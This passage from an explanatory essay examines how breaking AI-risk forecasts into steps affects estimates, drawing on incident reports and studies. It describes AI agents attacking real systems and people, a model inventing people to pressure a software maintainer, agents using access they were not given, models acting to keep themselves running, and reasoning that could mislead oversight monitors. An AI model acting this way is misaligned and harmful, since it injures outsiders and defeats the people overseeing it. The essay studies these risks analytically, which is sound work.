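### Whether dividing a forecast improves it

Asking about the parts can at least make people more consistent. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. In a group of 159 who first estimated what percentage were over 55, only 31% did.

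Asking "how many of the 100 participants" instead of asking for a percentage reduced the share to 25%. Making both changes reduced it to 11%, in a group of 360. The researchers could make both changes when they brief the official, by asking how many of 100 companies would deploy a system prone to the behaviour, and how many of the same 100 would deploy one that also caused damage.

Consistent estimates may still be badly wrong. If a student says that 50% of the men are over 55, 40% have had a heart attack and 35% are in both groups, the figures are consistent because the overlap is no larger than either group, but all three may be inaccurate. Tversky and Kahneman say that decomposition gives some protection against biases, but that intuition still plays a part in almost any probability judgement outside random sampling.

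Whether the multiplied figure is closer to the truth depends on how the errors in the steps combine. Suppose a direct estimate of some risk is typically wrong by a factor of 3, while an estimate for one of five steps is typically wrong by a factor of only 1.3. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about

1.3^√5 ≈ 1.8.

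Dividing the forecast into steps helps when the errors partly cancel. But if the forecaster errs in the same direction on all five steps, by a factor of 1.3 each time, the product is wrong by a factor of 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, which is slightly worse than if the forecast had not been divided.

This may explain why people who use the method disagree about it so much. In Kaufman's business example, the errors come from counting customers, so there is little reason to expect them all to be too high or all too low. Forecasters in a tournament get regular scores, so they can find out if their estimates are always too low. Someone estimating the path from a laboratory finding to an AI disaster has neither advantage, and their outlook on AI can bias the estimate for every step in the same direction.

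A good breakdown also includes alternative routes to the outcome, as well as the steps in each route. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a sports fan who reasons that the team will reach the playoffs if it beats team B, *or* if team B loses to both C and D. This breakdown is less likely to leave out a route than a list of things the team must do.

### From students and lawyers to officials

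None of these experiments asked officials about AI, so we can only infer that their results apply to the meeting with the researchers. Several of them tested professionals on their own subjects, which supports the inference. Analysts, doctors, mechanics and lawyers made much the same errors as students, and there is no obvious reason why officials would be different.

Adding steps can lower the calculated risk when the steps come with numbers, but make the harm seem more likely when they don't. Dividing the researchers' five steps into ten made the calculated risk far smaller. If the researchers had told the ten steps as a story without numbers, the added causes and motives might well have made the harm seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman found this effect when they added a motive for murder. Only 23% of students thought a man under investigation was more likely to have killed an employee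 than to be a drug addict. In another group, 50% thought he was more likely to have killed an employee to stop them from talking to the police than to be a drug addict.

Two officials may therefore judge the same ten steps very differently if one hears the story and the other sees the multiplication. The researchers could show one official both, which would at least reveal the conflict, and then ask which probabilities the official thinks are too low, or which part of the story was too easy to believe.

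Talking about the risk at all may also change how likely it seems. Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine, and so more frightening, regardless of the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. Leading researchers told the public about the remote possibility that new organisms might escape, and soon regretted it because people began to talk about hypothetical dangers as if they were real. AI researchers who describe a vivid disaster to explain a laboratory finding could have the same effect, even if they say the disaster is improbable.

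How a question is asked also affects people's risk estimates, perhaps more than the number of steps does. Slovic and colleagues also report an experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor, who asked four groups about the death rates of various illnesses, each in a different way. One group estimated how many people survive a heart attack for each person who dies, and their answers implied 131 deaths per 100,000 heart attacks. Another group was told how many people had died and estimated how many had survived, which implied 27,477. The true figure was 16,250. The two implied rates differed by a factor of about 210, though both questions were about a single event that wasn't divided into steps.

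## What has been observed at each step

The researchers in the running example gave each of their five steps a probability of 50% because they had no observed cases to count. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser, had broken into real computer systems and deleted real data, and several developers had published accounts of what their agents did. These accounts show that some of the steps have happened, at least in a mild form. The researchers could also use them to estimate the probability of several steps together, instead of multiplying a guess for each step.

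### The laboratory finding

In June 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published a study called "Agentic Misalignment". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the experimenters placed 16 leading language models in fictional companies, gave them harmless business goals and access to invented sensitive information, and let them send emails. In some scenarios, the model's goal conflicted with the company's new direction. All 16 models misbehaved in some form in scenarios where the experimenters had closed off the ethical options. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) reports that models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or keep themselves running.

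Sixteen out of sixteen is the number of models that misbehaved at least once, so a model that did so once in a hundred attempts would count the same as one that did so every time. Even an exact rate would only be the probability of misbehaviour in scenarios that the experimenters had designed to put models under pressure, and the official also needs to know how often such scenarios come up.

The main objection to the study is that it was contrived. Companies don't normally give an AI system a goal that conflicts with their plans and then remove every acceptable way to resolve the conflict. But events in 2026 showed that people can create a similar situation by accident.

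### A test that reached real people

The first step in the chain is that the behaviour also occurs outside tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that one of its tests had reached people outside the test. The test was a cybersecurity challenge for agents, which AISI had run 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, in order to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

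In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* that the targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI found that some of the agents' actions had limited real-world effects but found no resulting harm.

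The same run was the test, the deployment with dangerous access, and the misbehaviour, so "the behaviour leaves the laboratory" wasn't a separate step here. Someone who had given the first three steps 50% each would have counted one event as three separate steps and put its probability at 12.5%.

AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. This incident is an example of step 1 if the step means that the behaviour affects people who aren't part of a test, but not if it means that the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The first meaning is more useful because the official asked whether anyone would get hurt.

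The incident also weakens the objection that Anthropic's scenarios were contrived. AISI had misconfigured some of its runs, so that the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding the limits of the task. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) report in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* that OpenAI's agents, some of which faced an impossible task, looked for a way to cheat that same month. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In both cases, people had closed off the acceptable options by mistake, much as Anthropic's experimenters did on purpose. This explains only part of what happened at AISI, though, because some agents exceeded the task's limits even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

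It is less clear that these agents showed the same behaviour as the models in Anthropic's study, some of which acted to keep themselves running. AISI thinks Mythos 5 deceived people as a by-product of trying to finish its task. One outside expert told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face incident showed no sign of scheming, meaning pretending to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Step 1 has already happened, so its probability is 100%, if "the behaviour" means harming outsiders to finish an assigned task. If it means an AI system turning on its operators to save itself, none of these incidents is an example, and the researchers still have to guess the probability.

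Järviniemi and colleagues then tested how common the worst behaviour was. They gave eight models 100 simulated challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an uninvolved outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in between 0% and 8%.

None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use, because each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. The 60% is also a poor estimate for AISI's original test, where Mythos 5 took unauthorised action of any kind in only 9 of 43 runs (21%). Some models also suspected that the situation wasn't real. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning stated that its results were fabricated, so its 32% may not show what it would do on the real internet.

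### Access to something worth damaging

People have deployed agents where they can do damage (step 2). In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of the business SaaStr, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Wang and colleagues found many similar reports, including one of an assistant that deleted more than 200 emails after losing track of an instruction to only suggest deletions.

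The "someone" in step 2 can be the developer rather than a customer. Several of the most serious incidents involved models that developers were still testing or using internally, often without the safeguards they add before release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which nobody had decided to give the models internet access. The company had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the connection was live, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

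These examples don't give a percentage for step 2, because nobody has counted how many agents have access to something important. They also involve databases, email and money, while a chain that ends in mass casualties would need an agent with access to something much more dangerous. These incidents are weak evidence that anyone has given an agent that access.

### What the agents did

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI recorded 19 cases between January and early October 2026 in which its models ignored instructions or took unauthorised actions. In one, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. Both models went ahead after questioning in their written reasoning whether they should.

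The best documented case is the breach of a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from documents tabled in parliament. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to the agency that runs Medicare. The Australian government says the agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted anything.

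Other developers have had such cases too. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours cites a May 2026 METR assessment that lists 44 incidents inside leading AI companies where agents knowingly overstepped their instructions.

So step 3 has also happened. Estimating how often it happens requires putting agents in the same kind of situation repeatedly, which Wang and colleagues did with a system they call ROGUE-AI. The system uses a published incident report to rebuild the situation offline, along with a control version that lacks only the hazard blamed in the report. In the Replit case, the hazard was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. A routine check of the agent's own work therefore wiped the live records in the rebuilt version but did no damage in the control.

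Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications, covering 96 incidents, and ran five current models three times in each version. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of the control runs. Nearly all the harm therefore came from the hazard rather than from a general tendency of the models to do damage. The results also varied widely with the kind of situation. Seven of the nine replications involving several agents clearly reproduced the harm, but 11 of the 12 in a group where an attacker had hidden instructions in the material the agent read didn't reproduce it at all in the main runs.

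These probabilities are conditional on the agent being in a situation like one that has already gone wrong. To find the overall frequency of harm, they must be multiplied by how often agents meet such hazards. If a hazard turned up in one session in 10,000 and a model caused harm in 25% of those sessions, harm would occur in one session in 40,000. The 25% is roughly what Wang and colleagues measured, but the 1 in 10,000 is invented, and nobody has published a real figure.

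A replication can also differ from the original event. In ROGUE-AI's version of the Medicare breach, the models entered the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs with the hazard and in none of the 30 control runs. But they used a sign-in already saved in the browser, while OpenAI told the Australian agency that its agent had needed no account or password. The result shows how readily current models will use access they weren't meant to have, but it is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would repeat what OpenAI's did.

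Most of the harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued also has little to do with Anthropic's laboratory finding. Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone in the real world, 62 had no attacker, and in those the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. Another 10 mainly involved an agent going beyond its task, and in 7 the agent broke an explicit rule. An official who used all 72 as evidence for the researchers' chain would be including many accidents that caused harm in a different way.

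### Who noticed, and when

The record for step 4, that nobody stops the system in time, is discouraging. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, and emailed the agency on 10 September. Staff there read the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. In October, OpenAI added four cases to its list. All four were from June, and the company didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

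Anthropic found its three incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. In one incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site. The site's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it, and the model had used it to get into a security company.

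Sometimes a person intervened in time, or a model stopped itself. A human maintainer rejected the code at AISI. One of Anthropic's test models broke into a company's application, concluded that the company was real, and ended its attack. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

The share of known incidents that nobody stopped is not a reliable estimate for step 4. Anthropic searched for runs in which a model had gained unauthorised access, so every incident it found had already got past any safeguards against that access. Attempts that a safeguard blocked at once rarely become news either, and leaving them out would make the estimate too high. Attempts that nobody noticed are also missing, which would have the opposite effect.

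Experiments give a better idea of how well particular safeguards work. When Wang and colleagues required the user to confirm actions, the five models caused no harm. Adding a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm to 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left the figure between 83% and 98%. A simple prohibition was less effective in a replication of the Hugging Face incident, where 39 of 50 agents that couldn't finish their task posted on the message board despite a rule against messaging other agents.

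Järviniemi and colleagues found a reason to expect steps 3 and 4 to occur together. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by stating, on poor evidence, that its target was part of a simulation. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept the same justification. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have done so in one of the company's own incidents, and would not have flagged the model's behaviour. The bad reasoning is then a common cause of both steps, making the attack more likely and harder to catch. Someone who estimated the monitor's reliability from cases with honest reasoning would underestimate the probability of step 4.

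A correct answer to a direct question also doesn't show that a model will behave well. In one experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

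### Counting whole incidents

These incidents are evidence about several steps at once, so the researchers don't need to estimate each step and multiply. If *n* runs are reasonably alike, and *k* of them passed through all of the first four steps, then

P(steps 1 to 4 all happen in a run) ≈ k / n.

With the count, nobody has to imagine how likely step 4 would be if the first three steps had happened. The count already includes the effect of any common cause, such as Mythos 5's bad reasoning, and it automatically passes the re-division test.

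Two of the accounts give both numbers.

| Runs | Event counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | Unauthorised action against real people or organisations | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | Same | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | Same | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| AISI, the other five models | Same | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Anthropic's review | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |

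AISI's count covers only the first three steps, because it includes actions that people blocked. Anthropic's count also covers the fourth, at least in the sense that nobody stopped the model before it got in.

AISI's overall share is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, and the extra step can't explain much of that difference. AISI had deliberately opened the internet to agents working on one very hard challenge. Anthropic reviewed every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and in all three incidents it had told the model it had no access. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs had a live connection. If only 1,000 did, the share among those would be 0.6%, about 140 times Anthropic's overall share. A direct count avoids the problems of multiplication, but the result still depends on which runs are included in the denominator.

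The counts are also less certain than they look, because the runs weren't independent. At AISI, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so an unauthorised action in one run made further ones more likely. Four of Anthropic's six runs hit the same organisation, so it's safer to count the six as three incidents. Three incidents in 141,006 runs are compatible with a true frequency from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000.

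A frequency per run is also the wrong figure if step 3 covers any system over the next ten years. In that case, the first four steps have already happened in a mild form, however rare they are per run. The incidents that raise the first four probabilities should also lower the fifth, the researchers' 50% for severe damage, because that figure was a guess from before the incidents, which have mostly been minor. If the researchers only changed the first four figures from 50% to 100%, the chain's probability would rise from 3.1% to 50%, which would be too high.

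### What the counts leave out

We can't calculate a meaningful rate from OpenAI's 19 cases. The company found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of runs, and dividing 19 by at least two billion gives less than 1 in 100 million. If OpenAI's agents had broken into real systems as often as Anthropic's did, a single billion runs would have produced more than 40,000 such cases. Most of OpenAI's runs probably gave the agent no opportunity or reason to break in, since Anthropic's figure comes from tests that told the model to attack something. OpenAI may also have missed many cases or not disclosed them, and we can't tell from the published number how much each explanation contributes.

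Companies also choose what to report. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a voluntary system for disclosing misbehaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. A month later its list had grown to 19 cases, most of which dated from May or June. A plot of these cases by publication date would show a surge in the autumn that reflected when OpenAI looked and published, not when its agents misbehaved. Before announcing the system, OpenAI had said, in a statement quoted by TechRadar, that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for such reports.

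News reports have the same weakness, and some are wrong. Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents, corrected the details of 76, and found that 2 conflicted with their sources. An AI agent was blamed in one headline for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The number of incidents that met their criteria rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Wider use of agents, more news coverage and worse behaviour by agents could each explain the rise.

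Old rates may not apply to new models either. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. Järviniemi and colleagues don't know how much of that drop would carry over to real use, because Anthropic's newer models were also much better at recognising tests of their behaviour. They also found that when Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm it might do, so the same model's rate could rise in a place with fewer obstacles.

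Wang and colleagues saw a smaller change when they tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. That model caused harm in 12% of the runs with a hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same replications. This comparison covers only 63 of the 108 replications, partly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the others.

### From minor damage to severe

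The evidence is weakest for step 5. The most serious effect that Anthropic identified was access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. Lost data was the most common harm among the 72 real-world incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, occurring in 32 of them. The incidents that Wang and colleagues replicated include a mistaken transfer of $441,000. Such losses can be serious for the people who suffer them, but they are far smaller than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

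The lack of a severe incident in Anthropic's 141,006 runs sets only a loose upper limit on how often one happens. Suppose each run had the same independent probability *p* of causing severe damage. The probability of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁴¹⁰⁰⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/141,006, or 1 in 47,000. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one incident. But at a rate of 1 in 47,000, a billion runs would cause about 21,000 severe incidents. The true rate is surely far lower, but Anthropic has too few runs to show how much lower.

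More runs of the same kind would lower the limit without solving the problem, because severe damage probably needs different conditions. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal can't cause a disaster there. To cause one, the AI at step 2 would need access to something like a hospital network or a power grid, and the people responsible for those systems may watch them more closely than OpenAI watched its research agents. They may also have less time to react. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks and did little damage, but this doesn't establish how long a more dangerous failure would go unnoticed or what it would do in the meantime.

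## Risk models and what policymakers take from them

Counts of incidents can replace some guesses about minor harm, but for severe harm officials still depend on risk models. These are structured accounts of how a hazard leads to harm, with or without numbers. Before an official reads one, its authors have decided how many steps the path to harm has and which other routes to include.

### Three steps and nine bands

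Wisakanto and colleagues have turned probabilistic risk assessment, the method from nuclear safety, into a workbook for assessing AI systems. They tell assessors to split each scenario into steps, and give this simplified example:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | it exists) × P(harm occurs | it is misused).

With invented probabilities of 90%, 30% and 10%, the scenario has a probability of 2.7%. The last factor is conditioned only on misuse, but misuse requires the capability to exist, so the factor takes the first step as given too, and the formula uses the chain rule correctly. It has no obvious place for accidents, though. An assessor worried about an agent deleting a database by mistake would have to reword the middle step.

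Assessors also have to consider whether one step makes a later one more likely, and how many chances each step will have to occur during the period in question. Test results are partial evidence. If testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, assessors should check how closely the test resembles the scenario before using that figure.

For the final outcome, the assessor chooses one of nine likelihood bands instead of an exact probability. The highest band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. The assessor also chooses one of six severity levels, and a table combines the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9. Broad bands suit estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the table makes severity hard to overlook.

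The workbook is weaker on alternative routes. If several scenarios involve the same group of system features, its summary shows only the highest risk level among them. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging wouldn't hide the worst scenario, but as a result, extra routes add nothing to the headline result. Ten independent scenarios with a probability of 0.9% each have an 8.6% chance of producing at least one harm, yet the summary would look the same if there were only one such scenario. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice the difference. For overlapping routes, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that feed into it.

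When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the workbook keeps the highest estimate, which tends to overstate the danger of each scenario. Ignoring the extra routes understates the danger of the whole system. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Pathways without multiplication

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also maps risks step by step but doesn't assign probabilities to the steps. The paper covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each one, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of an example scenario. For weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a weapon, and the consequence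 is mass injury and death.

The flowcharts are meant to help find places to intervene. Extra steps help with this, because each box is something that somebody might prevent. They also can't lower the overall probability, because the flowcharts don't give one. But an official can't tell from the flowcharts which of the six risks to spend money on first. A detailed story can also make a harm seem more likely than it is, as the conjunction experiments showed.

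Chin also points out that some risks don't develop as a linear sequence of steps. For example, a small disruption in a tightly optimised supply chain can set off feedback loops that bring down the whole system. A step-by-step diagram represents such risks poorly, whether or not it assigns probabilities to the steps.

Developers of the most advanced models who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to carry out risk modelling. The code is voluntary but is meant to help companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. As Chin quotes it, the code defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which such a risk might materialise. That definition doesn't mention probabilities or how finely to divide a pathway,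 so one developer could meet it with a three-step model of a risk and another with a thirty-step model of the same risk.

### A model of cyberattacks with numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, came much closer to a full calculation. They modelled nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model, the expected damage per year is

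number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That means 50 successful attacks and $10 million in expected damage a year. An official who saw only the 1% success rate might not worry about it.

The probability of success covers the steps of the harm chain. Murray and colleagues started with a standard list of 14 tactics that attackers use, and left out any tactic whose failure wouldn't clearly stop the attack. In some models they also left out evading the defenders, or set its probability to 100%, because the probabilities of other steps already allowed for it. These rules protect against unnecessary steps and double counting. Where any one of several techniques would be enough, they combined them with an "or". The model of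 ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors, including those outside the chain.

The starting figures describe attacks without useful AI and come from historical data, case studies and expert review. To estimate how much AI would change them, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated the factors in the ransomware model, assuming attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. This took so long that for the other scenarios the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts, and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

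In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ more than tenfold. The larger disagreements were therefore about factors that a chain of probabilities would leave out.

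Murray and colleagues dealt with dependence partly by having every estimate assume a particular benchmark score, which makes the AI's ability an explicit common cause, much as Carlsmith recommended. Their simulation also takes all the numbers in each run from a single expert, unlike Bates's simulation, which mixes forecasters.

The third way is less reliable. They asked the experts to condition each step only on the one before it, and justified this by saying that the whole attack fails if any step fails. The shortcut works if nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones, as in the formula for misuse. But the tactics don't have to happen in the order listed. In the earlier two-worlds example, conditioning each step only on the previous one gives 0.5 × 0.66⁴, or 9.5%, less than half the true 19.8%. Holding the benchmark score fixed removes part of this error, but not the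 part from other shared causes, such as a badly defended target. A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used a simpler scenario with three quantities and three probabilities, and made each probability conditional on all the prior steps.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the risk. In the other two it seemed to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the historical estimates had. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and attackers can now use much stronger AI than the systems the study treated as the state of the art. The field is still young, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report from September 2026, describes its methods as resting on a small number of publications.

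### When a required step isn't required

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. One way to build one is to rule out a single step on the path to a harm. If the harm requires that step, it can't be more probable than the step, so a developer who shows that the step is nearly impossible doesn't have to estimate any of the others. This avoids multiplying a long list of guesses, but it relies heavily on the step being necessary.

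Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind in 2025 about the danger that a model used inside the company might secretly pursue its own aims. The company held that the model would need two abilities to cause severe harm this way, and that it didn't have both. Six outside reviewers then examined the argument, each working about one day a week for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they report that they drew up their own pathways to severe harm and found that it might not need those abilities, because ordinary unreliability in an important system could be enough.

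Their clearest counter-examples are two software failures that didn't involve AI. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. In both cases, one change got past the normal checks without anyone having to hide anything.

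Both examples were accidents, so they show how much damage a change to an important system can do, but not how easily a misaligned AI could get a harmful change approved. The Knight Capital loss was also less than half the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike outage passed that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. One such case is a good reason to doubt that a step is necessary, but it doesn't show how probable the other routes are.

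An official could greatly underestimate a risk by treating a step as required when it isn't. Suppose a developer shows that the step has a probability of 0.1%, and the official concludes that the risk is at most 0.1%. If another route avoids the step and has a probability of 2%, the risk is about 2%, and further evidence about the step can't bring it below that.

### Either side of a 1% threshold

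Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards at any hospital where an AI agent has at least a 1% chance of causing serious harm within a year. Two teams assess the same hospital. The first team breaks the path to harm into three steps, and the second divides each of those steps in two. Both teams estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

| First team's step | First team | Second team's steps | Consistent with first team | Second team |
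|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can change treatment records | 20% | The hospital adopts the agent; it gives the agent access to the records | 50%; 40% | 50%; 30% |
| The agent makes a dangerous change | 30% | It meets a confusing record; it handles the record wrongly | 60%; 50% | 60%; 40% |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 30% | Automatic checks miss it; staff miss it | 50%; 60% | 50%; 40% |
| Serious harm | 1.8% | | 1.8% | 0.7% |

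The second team's estimates all look reasonable, and none is more than 20 percentage points below the consistent figure. But the hospital now falls below the threshold, so it doesn't need the safeguards. Poor conditioning could explain the last estimate, since errors that automatic checks miss are probably harder for staff to spot too.

The second team's list is still better for choosing a safeguard. The first team's chain shows that somebody should correct dangerous changes, but not who. With the finer list, the regulator can see that a second staff check might help. If that check halved the 60% in the consistent column, the total would fall from 1.8% to 0.9%. Unfortunately, the finer list is also more likely to make the check look unnecessary.

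A detailed chain can also make the problem look easier to solve than it is, because it lists more steps and blocking any one of them seems to be enough. If the hospital stops the agent from changing records, this chain's probability drops to zero. But staff might follow the agent's bad advice when they change the records themselves. If that route has a 1.5% chance of causing serious harm, the hospital is still above the threshold.

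The 0.7% (0.72% before rounding) is also for one hospital and one year. Over ten years with independent risks, the chance of serious harm at that hospital is 7%. Among 200 similar hospitals with independent risks, the chance that at least one suffers serious harm in a given year is 76%. A hidden flaw shared by all the hospitals' agents could make that chance much lower, but many hospitals could then be harmed at once. The expected number of hospitals harmed per year is 1.4 in either case.

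A threshold for probability alone also ignores severity. A 0.7% chance of 10,000 deaths means about 70 expected deaths, while a 3% chance of 10 deaths means 0.3, yet only the second risk exceeds the 1% threshold. Murray and colleagues want regulators to define thresholds by expected harm, which would correctly rank the first risk above the second. Wisakanto and colleagues add that for global catastrophes, even a probability far below 1% can mean a large expected harm. But expected harm is calculated from the probability, so it carries over any mistake the second team made.

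AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. If a model does well enough on a test of a dangerous capability, the company applies certain safeguards. This decision doesn't depend on how anyone divides the later steps toward harm. Murray and colleagues object that this approach leaves the risk unmeasured, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

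### The case against using these probabilities

Some critics think governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of existential risk at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement, and that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI.

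Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident because they have records of similar drivers. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them work out how often a large one should occur. Extinction from AI has no comparable record. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that an estimate of extinction risk based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably be very low, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

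That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

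Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show which forecasters to trust. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second who is just as good except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the perfect one would score better on a common scoring rule. They conclude that such overestimates are undetectable in practice. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives about 100,000, and if all those events have probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. But nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble an AI catastrophe, so their conclusion still holds in practice.

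Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they can do, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't one. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk means 800,000, so it matters which figure an official believes. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the higher one could lead governments to take drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

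This objection is strong against an estimate of extinction risk made by multiplying several guesses. It is weaker against a model of ransomware, where many of the starting figures come from records. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to existential risk, and they support forecasting AI's progress and its economic effects. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible, rather than rely on estimates of extinction. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk.

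One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse, and that a good policy should still help if the risk turns out to be high. Another pointed out that policymakers need to know how much difference a measure would make, and they can't work that out from a single probability of doom. That is a reason to divide the path into steps, since most measures act on particular steps.

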